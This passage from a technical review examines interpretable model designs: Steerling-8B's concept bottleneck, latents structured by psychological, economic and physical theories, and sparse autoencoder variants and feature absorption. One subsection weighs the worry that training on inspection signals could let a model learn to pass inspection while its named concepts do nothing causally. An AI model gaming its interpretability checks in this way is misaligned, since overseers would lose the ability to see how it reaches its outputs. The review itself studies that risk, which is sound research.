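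The comparison also covers a narrower range of training compute than the stated three orders of magnitude. The models without concepts used 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations and those with concepts used 10¹⁹ to 3 × 10²⁰, so the two ranges overlap by only about a factor of ten. The range reaches three orders of magnitude only if it includes Steerling-8B itself, at 7.6 × 10²² operations, and the team did not train a version of that model without concepts.

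The small concept models helped predict the loss of Steerling-8B. A fit that allows for a minimum achievable loss predicted 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. A plain power law predicted 2.25, so the rapid improvement of the small concept models did not continue.

On seven standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%. The other models had used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

| Model | Average | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (exam questions) | Average without GSM8K |
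|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 44.4 | 46.4 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 13.1 | 45.9 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 17.4 | 48.2 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 48.7 | 65.4 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 46.4 | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 70.3 | 65.9 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.5 | 63.7 | 67.3 |

The six other models average 57.8%, so Steerling-8B is about 11% below them in relative terms, close to the team's figure of roughly 10%. Its lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek depends on GSM8K, where mid-training on math-heavy data raised its score from 14.0% to 44.4%. Without GSM8K, both models are ahead of it. These comparisons show that a model with a concept module can be useful, but they can't isolate the module's effect on performance because the models also differ in training data and compute.

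There is clearer evidence that a stricter bottleneck hurts performance. The team trained models of about 1.5 billion parameters on the same data, with and without the residual. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a text, levelled off at about 31% without the residual, compared with 36% with it. Loss was also worse throughout. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Ismail and colleagues, who had reported that their design without a residual performed almost as well as ordinary models at three sizes. The team kept the residual in Steerling-8B, which avoids the drop in performance but gives up the strict bottleneck.

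### Four measures of interpretability

The team tracked four metrics as compute increased:

- *Concept loss* is L_concept on new text.
- *Independence loss* is L_indep on new text.
- *Concept contribution* is the share of the logits that comes from known and unknown concepts rather than the residual.
- *Known concept alignment* is Mistral's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens that a concept's vector promotes most fit the concept's name.

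For each metric, they fitted a curve that approaches a limit as compute grows, then used the small diffusion models to predict Steerling-8B's results. The R² values are for the small models.

| Metric | Better if | R² | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.65 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 0.73 | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.52 | 91.9% | 87.6% |
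| Known concept alignment | Higher | 0.64 | 3.87 | 3.77 |

All four improved with compute in both types of model, which is the main evidence for the claim that larger models become easier to interpret. The fits are only moderately good, with R² between 0.51 and 0.70 for the autoregressive models. Several of the fitted limits equal the best possible value, such as a contribution of 100%, which the team takes as a sign that the data are insufficient to determine the true limit. The predicted concept contribution was close to the actual value, but the residual share was 12.4%, about 50% higher than the 8.1% implied by the prediction.

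More training did not always help within a single run either. During Steerling-8B's pretraining, concept loss fell and then slowly rose, alignment peaked near 4 in the first third, and independence loss rose sharply in the last third. The team attributes the rise in independence loss to masking too many tokens and relying less on the true labels. Mid-training partly corrected it.

The concept loss is hard to interpret because almost every concept is absent from any given chunk. In the test of Atlas on held-out text, chunks had about eight predicted concepts each. If the loss is averaged over all 33,732 concepts, as its small value suggests, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would score about 0.0023, not far above Steerling-8B's 0.002. Steerling-8B still detects concepts much better than chance. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports a ranking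 score (AUC) of 96.2%, where chance is 50%.

### How much passes through the known concepts

The contribution metric adds up the sizes of the parts without regard to sign:

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

Very different predictions can therefore have the same score:

| Known | Unknown | Residual | Logit | Contribution metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2.0 | −1.5 | +0.5 | 1.0 | 87.5% |
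| +0.1 | +3.4 | +0.5 | 4.0 | 87.5% |
| +3.4 | +0.1 | +0.5 | 4.0 | 87.5% |

In the first row, the known and unknown parts mostly cancel, and the residual supplies half of the net logit. In the second row, the known concepts supply only 2.5% of the logit. Reading the named concepts would tell someone a lot about the prediction in the third row but almost nothing about the one in the second.

Steerling-8B's score of 87.6% also combines known and unknown concepts, as does the figure of over 84% in the release announcement. The June results do not give the known concepts' share separately, so they do not show how much of a typical prediction passes through named concepts. One experiment suggests that the unknown concepts matter a lot. When the team compressed the unknown concepts' vectors to save memory, the contribution metric fell from about 90% to 80%, although the design of the known part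 had not changed.

The contribution metric has another weakness. If û raised every logit by 3, the metric would increase but the predictions would stay the same, because only differences between logits affect the probabilities. Comparing the logits of the chosen token and the highest-scoring alternative would avoid this.

Removing the residual from the finished model tests more directly how much the model relies on it. Guide Labs found that removing it had only a small effect on several benchmarks. That is better evidence than the metric provides that the model does not rely mainly on the residual, but the test leaves the unknown concepts in place. Removing those as well would show how well the model performs with only the known concepts.

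### Editing and steering

Because the output layer is linear, we can calculate in advance how editing a concept will change the logits. If a known concept has strength 0.8 and K·W_y = 2, setting the strength to zero lowers the logit of y by exactly 1.6. This requires holding the residual ε at its old value, because recomputing ε after the edit would cancel the change. The calculation covers only one position in one pass through the model, and a changed token affects everything the model writes afterwards.

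Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* describes removing a concept with edits of this kind. To promote a concept, the company instead adds the concept's vector to the hidden states at masked positions, from a chosen layer onwards. The remaining layers then process the altered states nonlinearly, so the exact formula no longer predicts the result.

The team tested this steering on 72 random concepts after pretraining. It used Mistral to score each text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and on how well it read. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

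| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but the text was worse. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active in the bottleneck, however strongly the team added their vectors. The team attributes this to the model never having encountered such additions in training. They therefore added two losses during mid-training. One trains a concept's latent to activate when its vector is added, and the other trains the model to produce the concept's characteristic words. This made steering about as good as prompting had been before mid-training, but the model's response to steering now comes partly from these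 losses, not from the bottleneck alone.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to use the concepts to correct the model's mistakes. They gave Steerling-8B descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognised those who needed urgent attention. It recognised 47 of 132 dangerous cases written by doctors and missed the other 85. For each case, the researchers chose the 20 concepts whose activations best separated recognised from missed cases, then set those activations directly in the bottleneck.

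The best setting switched these concepts off, which corrected 17 of the 85 misses but made 25 of the 47 correct answers wrong. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and made 29 correct answers wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant. The edits therefore changed the answers, but choosing concepts related to the danger worked no better than choosing at random.

The test has limits. The researchers selected concepts by their activations, not their names, and classified the answers by searching for keywords. They describe the concepts as medical, although the Atlas library is general and only 8% of it concerns medicine. Other methods also performed poorly on a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Steering with a sparse autoencoder changed no answers. The best method, adding a direction computed from the model's own hidden states, corrected 19 of 79 misses and spoiled 4 of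 65 correct answers. The study is still a useful warning that knowing exactly how a concept affects the logits does not make the concept a good control for the model's behaviour.

### Does the training produce only an appearance?

In a short forum post titled *Steerling-8B*, a reader of the release announcement objected to the whole approach, arguing that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The reader called this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. The model may then learn to pass the inspection, which would make the signals uninformative.

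*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets out five conditions for an inherently interpretable model, which allow a more precise version of the objection:

- *Nativeness*: the latents in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
- *Agreement*: the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention, within a stated tolerance.
- *Validity*: the interventions put the model in states that its training covered.
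- *Interpretation*: the description of each latent accurately says what it encodes.
- *Coverage*: the latents account for at least a stated fraction of the prediction, and the explanation reports what is left over.

The objection is wrong about the last step of the computation, where each concept adds a term to the logit. Removing that term while holding the residual fixed changes the logit by the predicted amount. But the arbitrary vector (0, −4) in the earlier example would pass the same test. Nativeness and agreement follow from the algebra, so they cannot show that a concept's name is accurate.

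Interpretation and coverage are therefore the important conditions, but there is less evidence for them. The team recognises that leakage would violate the interpretation condition, but none of its four metrics measures leakage. One way to look for it would be to replace the predicted concepts with the true labels, as Parisini and colleagues did. The team sets no minimum fraction for coverage and counts unknown concepts towards the total.

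Two of the metrics are also training losses, and training raises a third, concept contribution, by shrinking the residual. Good scores on these three show that the training worked, but we would expect them even if the objection were right. Known concept alignment is more informative, because no pretraining loss directly links a concept's vector to particular words. Its score of 3.73 after pretraining is the best evidence that the names mean something inside the model.

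This result occurs because, when the output layer receives the true labels, a concept's vector contributes only in chunks that have the label, so the token-prediction loss trains the vector to promote words that are common in those chunks. In the 1.5-billion-parameter models, alignment reached about 3.7 when the true labels continued to replace predictions half of the time, and stalled near 2.6 when the team phased them out. The link between a concept and its words exists in the text, and the labels tie it to these particular latents. The team did not train a model on shuffled labels, which would show how much of each score depends on the concepts being real. The team criticises sparse autoencoders because random baselines can match them on some tests, so a similar check of its own method would be reasonable.

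Even an accurate concept may explain less than a user expects. The team acknowledges that the labels mostly describe what a passage is about. The model also computes the concepts from its hidden state after all 32 layers. In one example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model advises spreading the risk. The two concepts that contribute most are "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". A model that recommended buying the single stock might well activate both too.

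## Latents laid out by psychological and physical theories

A list of concepts doesn't specify how one concept should affect another, but a scientific theory can. For example, in a psychological theory where beliefs and desires cause actions, someone who wants lunch but believes the nearest café is closed will walk to a different one. Some researchers therefore give each latent a role in a theory and connect the latents as the theory describes. This makes the latents easy to name and edit, but the measurements may not determine every latent in the theory.

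### Beliefs, desires and goals

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi et al., 2026) trains a model to predict where simulated pedestrians are heading. The 24 possible destinations fall into six categories, such as food and study. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and a set of destinations they believe to be open. Every destination is open, so any belief that one is closed is false.

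For each trip, the simulator picks a category, then a destination in that category that the pedestrian believes is open, and then a route that is roughly the shortest. Suppose a pedestrian chooses among four food places with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%. If they come to believe that the first is closed, the probabilities for the other three become 60%, 20% and 20%.

The model follows the belief-desire-intention theory of action. It computes 24 desire latents from ten earlier trips to estimate the pedestrian's preferences. It then computes 24 belief latents from those trips and five recent ones to estimate whether the pedestrian believes each place is open. A final network predicts the destination from these latents and an unlabelled encoding of the current route. Past trips can therefore affect the prediction only through the named latents, which the current route bypasses.

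Training minimises a loss with three parts:

L = L_goal + L_desire + 5·L_belief

The first part is the negative log probability of the true destination. The second is the KL divergence between the true and predicted preferences. The third is a cross-entropy over the 24 beliefs, in which a place believed closed counts five times as much as one believed open.

All the labels come from the simulator. Nobody has such labels for real pedestrians, and it may not be possible to infer them from routes alone. For example, someone who never goes to the gym may dislike it or believe it is closed. So Doering and colleagues do not claim that the latents are identifiable without labels.

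To measure how much accuracy is lost by forcing predictions through the named latents, they trained a control model with the same encoders and labels. Its final network could use the full encodings of past trips instead. The table shows how often each model's top choice was correct. The first three rows are for predictions made halfway along the route.

| Test | Control | Belief and desire channels |
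|---|---|---|
| Familiar pedestrians | 31.5% | 36.3% |
| New pedestrians | 27.5% | 36.1% |
| Familiar pedestrians, new combinations of beliefs | 28.5% | 34.4% |
| Repeat with five random seeds | 25.3% | 19.6% |
| Repeat with more false beliefs | 30.2% | 30.5% |

The main results show no drop in performance, but the five-seed repeat shows a drop of almost 6 percentage points. The researchers conclude only that the structured model is competitive, which seems right given the conflicting results.

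The belief latents are the weak part of the model. They were correct about 76% of the time, but pedestrians believe only 13.5% of places are closed, so always answering "open" would be correct about 86% of the time. A fairer measure is the F1 score for closed places, which accounts for both false alarms and misses. The model scored 39%, while calling every place closed would score 24%. With more false beliefs in the data, the model's score rose to 52%, which the researchers attribute to better training data, but calling every place closed would also score higher, at 46%. Removing the belief channel changed the accuracy of the predicted destinations by less than 1 percentage point.

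### Changing one channel at a time

Halfway through each trip, the researchers then replaced the desire latents with their average for trips in another category, while holding the other channel and the observed route fixed. The probability of destinations in that category rose by about 15 percentage points. When they instead used an artificial set of preferences for that category alone, the probability rose by about 34 points.

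To test the belief channel, the researchers marked the pedestrian's true destination as closed and the alternatives in its category as open. The destination's probability fell by only 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. Simulated pedestrians never walk to a place they believe is closed, so a model that had learned this rule would have lowered the probability to zero. When the researchers averaged the results for each pedestrian, the effect remained clear for new pedestrians but became borderline for familiar ones (p = 0.052). The belief latents hardly function as the theory says beliefs should, even though they are in the right place in the architecture.

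A harder test compared the edited model with the simulator, which applied the same change in belief or desire to a simulated pedestrian and selected a new destination. The model's top choice of destination matched the simulator's in 6–22% of cases, depending on the type of edit and the data.

### Latents built from utility functions

Ma, Liang and Li (2026), in *Behavior Learning (BL)*, start from the economic theory that people choose the option with the highest utility, subject to constraints. Their models consist of blocks that score an option y in a situation x:

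B(x, y) = λ₀·tanh(u) − λ₁·ReLU(c) − λ₂·|t|

Here u, c and t are learned polynomials in x and y, and the λs are non-negative weights. The first term represents preferences. The second penalises exceeding a limit, such as a budget, and the third penalises violating an equation. The probability of an option is proportional to exp(B/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. Larger models feed the outputs of some blocks into others. On ten standard prediction tasks, a small layered version performed about as well as the best conventional methods.

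In one example, the researchers trained a single block to predict median house prices in Boston and interpreted it as the decision of a "representative buyer". They called the three terms preference, budget and belief. Crime appeared only in the belief term, which they took to suggest that buyers see crime as influencing other people's behaviour rather than their own preferences. The data are weak evidence for this because they describe prices and neighbourhoods and do not record what buyers believed.

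The model's accuracy does not support this interpretation either. Ma and colleagues prove that any optimisation problem can be rewritten as utility maximisation, and that a large enough model can approximate any continuous, positive probability density. Such a model could fit the prices well even if no buyer maximised utility.

The names of the terms can be arbitrary. If c is positive throughout the data, ReLU(c) equals |c|, so a "budget" term and a "belief" term can compute the same value, and swapping their names would not change any prediction.

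An identifiable variant avoids this by replacing ReLU(c) with the smooth function log(1 + eᶜ) and |t| with t². Under the theorem's assumptions, two models with the same architecture and the same utility function must have the same parameters, except that the sign of t remains undetermined because t and −t have the same square. For classification, models that differ only in the overall scale of the utility also count as equivalent.

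The theorem assumes that distinct terms are linearly independent. This excludes cases such as 4·y² and 1·(2y)², which are the same function written with different weights and polynomials. In practice, someone therefore has to fix the scale of each polynomial.

This kind of identifiability also does not show that the theory is true. The estimated parameters converge to the true ones under the assumption that the data came from a model of this form. Linear regression can likewise have unique best-fitting coefficients even when the true relationship is curved. The paper also claims that its method can recover the true model when this assumption fails, but the theorem it cites only guarantees that the predicted probabilities converge. The identifiability theorem does not cover the Boston example, which used the original blocks.

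### Displacement from acceleration

Physical latents have the advantage that instruments can often measure the quantities they represent. Liu, Vlachas and Chatzi (2026), in *Deep Bayesian Filtering for Nonlinear Structural System Identification*, compare several models on a simulated building frame in an earthquake. The models receive acceleration measurements from ten channels. One of them, the neural extended Kalman filter, has a displacement latent q and a velocity latent v for each channel. A network learns to compute the acceleration a from these latents and the ground motion. Fixed equations then update the latents after each time step Δt:

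v_new = v + Δt·a
q_new = q + Δt·v_new

The filter compares the predicted acceleration with the measured one and corrects the latents. The equations rule out many latents that an ordinary latent-variable model could learn. For example, an arbitrary mixture of displacement and velocity would generally violate them. The equations also fix the latents' units, because the model has to match measured accelerations without learning a separate output scale.

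Measured accelerations do not fix the starting position or velocity. Suppose the time step is one second and the accelerations are 1, −2 and 1 cm/s². These fit both path A, which starts at rest at 0 cm, and path B, which starts at 3 cm moving at 0.5 cm/s.

| Time | Acceleration during the step | Displacement, path A | Displacement, path B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1 cm/s² | 1 cm | 4.5 cm | 3.5 cm |
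| 2 s | −2 cm/s² | 0 cm | 4 cm | 4 cm |
| 3 s | 1 cm/s² | 0 cm | 4.5 cm | 4.5 cm |

Both paths produce the same acceleration record. On path A, the point comes to rest where it started. On path B, it ends 1.5 cm from where it started and is still moving. In general, acceleration determines displacement only up to an offset and a linear trend, d₀ + v₀t, so the latent named "displacement" has an arbitrary part.

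Liu and colleagues remove the offset and trend before comparing the latents with the true displacements, so the comparison can show whether the model recovered the vibrations, but not whether the earthquake left the building permanently out of place.

A known law of force could supply the missing information. If a spring's acceleration is always −4q, in suitable units, then an acceleration of −2 means q is 0.5. But here the network learns the relationship between displacement and acceleration, so it could learn the same relationship shifted by 3 cm. Two accurate displacement readings at different times would determine both the offset and the trend.

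A latent can also have the right physical meaning but follow the wrong dynamics. In these experiments, forecasting errors were about three to five times as large as reconstruction errors. During reconstruction, each new measurement corrects the latents, which can hide mistakes in the learned dynamics. A forecast gets no corrections after its starting period. Liu and colleagues conclude that physical structure made the latents easier to interpret but did not necessarily make the predicted dynamics accurate.

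### Two structures in the same questionnaires

Psychological latents are harder to check because no instrument measures them directly. In *Different representation learning objectives recover distinct latent structures* (2026), Cao, Kyriakides and Vrasidas examined how much the training objective affects the latents recovered. They used 757 matched teacher–child pairs from preschools in Cyprus, with up to 96 teachers. The teachers answered 139 questions about themselves, on subjects such as burnout and wellbeing, and 82 about each child's behaviour.

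The researchers first applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the children's data to find the directions of greatest variation. They sorted the children into four groups, from "high adaptive functioning" to "high behavioral risk". They then trained two encoders with InfoNCE, the type of loss used in CEBRA, to place each child's latents near those of the child's teacher. A third, multi-task model also had to predict the child's behaviour.

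The table shows how often the right child was among the ten closest to a teacher, which would happen 1.3% of the time by chance. It also shows how much the groups found in each representation differed on three behaviour questionnaires. The F statistic compares variation between groups with variation within them, and is about 1 when the groups do not differ.

| Objective | Right child in top ten | F, difficulties | F, social behaviour | F, classroom behaviour |
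|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 2.0% | 161.8 | 682.5 | 834.1 |
| Contrastive | 56.1% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Multi-task | 4.4% | 1.5 | 3.6 | 16.9 |

PCA and the contrastive objective clearly organised the same data in different ways, and Cao and colleagues conclude that the latent structure depends on the objective as well as the data. They also see a trade-off between matching teachers to children and representing behaviour, but the evidence is weaker. They tried only one version of the combined objective, and the multi-task model's loss started at about 5,000, compared with 30 for the contrastive model, so the prediction task may have overwhelmed the matching task. A linear model trained on the multi-task model's latents still failed to predict children's difficulties, with an R² of −0.009.

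The four behavioural groups may not be natural categories either. The clustering method, k-means, always produces the requested number of groups. The large F values are unsurprising because the researchers compared the groups on the same questionnaires they had used to form them. An earlier attempt used a different representation and a clustering method that can leave children ungrouped. It found no stable groups and classified all 770 children in the wider sample as noise.

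The matching result also has more than one explanation. The researchers tested retrieval on the same 757 pairs they used for training, so the network may have memorised some of them. The teachers also completed the questionnaires about the children, so the network could match pairs using each teacher's rating habits. The latents would then reflect those habits rather than a relationship between teacher and child. Ratings of the same children by a second adult would help separate these explanations.

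## What sparse autoencoders assume about features

The theories in the previous section specify what each latent means. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) assumes only that a network stores its features as directions in activation space, with few of them active at once. Training finds latents that fit this description, and people name them afterwards. SAE variants make different assumptions about how many features are active and how concepts are arranged, so they can find different concepts in the same network.

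### From superposition to a training objective

Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores three features in superposition, with directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0)
d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the layer's activation is (1, 0), the first feature could be active with strength 1. But the three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 2, 1 and 1 produce the same activation, as do 3, 2 and 2. The activation's two numbers cannot determine three strengths without a further assumption. If we assume that as few features as possible are active, the only solution is the first feature alone with strength 1.

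An SAE applies this assumption to a network whose feature directions are unknown. An encoder computes the strengths f from an activation vector x, and a decoder rebuilds x from them:

f = ReLU(W x + b)
x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b′

The directions dᵢ form the *dictionary*, which usually has many more entries than x has dimensions. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

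The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second, the *L1 penalty*, favours sparse solutions. In the example, the penalty term is λ for the first answer and 4λ for strengths of 2, 1 and 1. The dictionary directions have length 1 because training could otherwise double a direction and halve its strength, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

### The first results on language models

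*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied this objective to a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model. Individual neurons in such models are often hard to interpret. For example, one responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail. It argued that the typical latent was interpretable and that several did not correspond to any neuron.

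"Towards Monosemanticity" uses a simple encoder partly because it scales to large datasets. The paper also raises the concern that a more powerful algorithm might recover features from the activations that the network itself could not access. It takes no position on whether networks are really composed of such features or the features are just a convenient description.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) lists latents from language models that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script. These examples show that SAEs can find recognisable concepts, but a latent can appear to match a concept on the examples that activate it most and still miss many other examples of that concept.

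### How many latents are active

The L1 penalty makes every active latent too weak, including those that correspond to real features. Suppose one feature is present with strength a, and a latent with the correct direction represents it with activation f. The loss is then (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1.

Later variants control sparsity in other ways. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) explains that gated SAEs remove this shrinkage by choosing which latents are active separately from estimating how strong they are. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) compares several other variants.

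| Variant | How it limits activity | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Penalises the total strength of the latents | The number of active features varies, and weaker total activity is better |
| TopK | Keeps the k highest-scoring latents on each input | Every input needs about the same number of features |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the highest-scoring latents across a batch, k per input on average | The number varies, but its average is known |
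| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each latent and penalises the number active | The number varies, and scores below the threshold are noise |
| Matryoshka | Makes progressively larger parts of the dictionary each reconstruct the input | General features can do much of the work without specific ones |

The difference between TopK and BatchTopK matters when some inputs are more complex than others. With k = 40, TopK allows 40 latents each for a comma and a technical term, while BatchTopK could use 10 for the comma and 70 for the term. After training, BatchTopK replaces the competition within a batch with a fixed threshold, so the result for one input does not depend on the others.

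None of these rules determines how finely the dictionary should divide concepts. A larger dictionary may replace one latent for punctuation with separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, which researchers call *feature splitting*. Bussmann and colleagues cite an experiment that compared a dictionary with one twice its size. Only a third of the larger dictionary's latents represented new concepts. The others represented concepts similar to those in the smaller one, but more sparsely. A dictionary can also have a lower loss without having meaningful latents. Shi and colleagues describe a simple distribution on which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower total loss than the best dictionary of two.

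### Feature absorption

Sparsity can also distort a latent that seems to have a clear meaning. Let p and c be orthogonal unit vectors, where p is the direction for "starts with S" and c is the direction for "snake". The word "snake" activates both features, so its activation is p + c. If we ignore their other features, other words that start with S have the activation p.

The obvious dictionary has one latent for p and one for c. Another has one for p and one for the merged direction (p + c)/√2:

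| Word | Separate latents | L1 penalty (÷ λ) | With the merged latent | L1 penalty (÷ λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another S-word | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| "Snake" | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but the merged version has a lower sparsity penalty and therefore a lower loss. Its first latent computes ReLU(x·(p − c)), which is 0 for "snake" and 1 for other S-words, so it now represents "starts with S, unless the word is snake". Merging lowers the loss by the same amount each time "snake" occurs, however rare the word is, so more data would not remove the exception.

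*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this *feature absorption*. It proved that an SAE can move continuously from the separate dictionary to the absorbed one while reconstruction stays perfect and the penalty falls steadily. The proof does not fix the length of the merged direction, so the penalty on the joint input falls from 2 to 1 rather than to 1.41.

One experiment tested the idea with four known features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one feature appeared only together with another, more general feature, the general feature's latent stopped responding to inputs that contained both. An imperfect hierarchy also weakened the response. When the specific feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time, the general latent's activation on inputs containing both was 0.67 instead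 of 1.

The researchers also found absorption in a Gemma Scope SAE. One latent identified words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". A latent specific to that word activated instead. Its direction had about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" component as the first latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that component. Setting the "short" latent to zero strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but had no significant effect if the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent.

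The intervention is good evidence for absorption in that latent. A wider search found absorption in every SAE tested, with average rates of up to about 0.35 according to a summary by Shi and colleagues. The rate is the number of detected absorptions divided by the number of words that a linear classifier correctly assigns to a letter. It rose with dictionary size and sparsity. The measure is conservative because it requires the main latent to be inactive and a single other latent to activate in its place. *SAEBench* (2025) therefore adds a way to detect partial absorption and cases where several latents replace the main one.

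Changing the L1 penalty to a limit on the number of active latents does not solve the problem, since merging still reduces two latents to one. A general latent can also replace the specific ones. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, which also calls this absorption, derives when it lowers the loss under a penalty of λ per active latent. Suppose k specific concepts from one family are active, and each adds a part of size α to a shared family direction. Separate latents cost kλ. A single family latent costs λ, but it leaves a squared error of kα². It is therefore cheaper when

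λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.5 for two active concepts and about 0.31 for five. The best dictionary therefore depends on both the concepts and how many related ones tend to occur together.

### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE discourages absorption by training the early latents in the dictionary to reconstruct the input without the later ones. Its loss sums the reconstruction errors for several nested sets of latents, for example the first 2,048, the first 6,144 and so on, up to the whole dictionary.

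In the "snake" example, suppose the smallest set contains only the latent for "starts with S". If that latent activates on "snake", it reconstructs p and leaves an error of 1. If "snake" has been absorbed, the latent does not activate and the error is 2. The full dictionary still reconstructs the word perfectly, but the smaller set now adds a penalty for the exception.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested this on artificial features arranged in a tree. The Matryoshka SAE recovered them almost exactly, while an ordinary SAE showed absorption. The Matryoshka version also adjusted its sparsity to match the true average number of active features, which researchers do not know for a real network.

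They then trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. These are the results at an average of 40 active latents:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE also did better at removing one concept without disturbing others. Automated ratings of its latents' interpretability were about the same as for BatchTopK, and training took about 50% longer. The gains are large for a small loss in reconstruction, at least on concepts with a clear hierarchy. However, the order of the latents depends partly on the training loss. A feature is placed early if it reduces the reconstruction error enough, so a frequent or strong feature can come early without being general. The researchers also choose the sizes of the nested sets, and a language model's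 concepts need not divide at those points.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) instead changes the encoder to use matching pursuit, which selects a latent, subtracts its contribution, and uses what remains to select the next one. A specific latent can then add detail to a general one that is already active.

### Encoders as projections

So far we have assumed that each concept has a direction and asked whether training finds it. Hindupur and colleagues show that the encoder also limits which concepts a single latent can isolate. Most SAE encoders compute a score for each latent and then move the scores to the nearest point in a permitted set, an operation called *projection*. Three encoders would treat scores of (0.8, 0.5, −0.3) as follows:

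| Encoder | Permitted set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No negative values | (0.8, 0.5, 0) |
| TopK with k = 1 | No negative values, at most one above zero | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| SpaDE | No negative values, and a total of 1 | (0.65, 0.35, 0) |

JumpReLU combines two such projections. With a threshold of 0.6 for every latent, it would give (0.8, 0, 0).

The encoder's form determines where in activation space a latent can be active. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this region is one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts form clusters at 1, 2 and 3 along a single direction. A latent can be active above a threshold or below one, so it can isolate the first or last cluster but not the middle one. These encoders therefore assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from all the others. TopK latents compete to be active, which allows more flexible regions, but TopK assumes that concepts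 differ in angle and that each needs the same number of latents.

Several latents together can isolate concepts that a single latent cannot. For example, if one latent is active above 1.5 and another is active below 2.5, both are active only for the middle cluster. Zhang and colleagues prove that even a group of ReLU latents cannot isolate a concept that surrounds another, such as a ring around a cluster. Their results show which concepts suitable latents could represent, but not whether training will find those latents.

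Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, the Sparsemax Distance Encoder, for concepts that flat boundaries cannot separate and that need different numbers of latents. Each latent has a *prototype*, a learned point in activation space. Its score is the negative squared distance from the input to the prototype, multiplied by a scaling factor. With prototypes at 1, 2 and 3 and a factor of 1, an input of 2 has scores of (−1, 0, −1). Projecting the scores onto non-negative values that sum to 1 gives (0, 1, 0), so only the middle latent is active.

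The first test used two-dimensional clusters. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 score of 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but no more than about 0.5 on one that it could not. SpaDE reached 1 on both clusters, and TopK did comparatively poorly on both.

A second test used five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, so no small value of k suited all five. The other encoders used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters. SpaDE also had the most specialised latents on activations from a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and on a vision model's activations for ten classes of photographs. In the vision test, it had latents with perfect F1 scores for four classes, including French horns and petrol pumps.

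These experiments support the claim that different encoders find different concepts. They are weaker evidence that SpaDE is better in general, because the tests used mutually exclusive groups that form clusters, and SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge both points and note that SpaDE can split one concept into overly specific latents. They compare their argument with the earlier results on disentanglement, where success also depended on assumptions that matched the data.

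### Concepts that lie on curves

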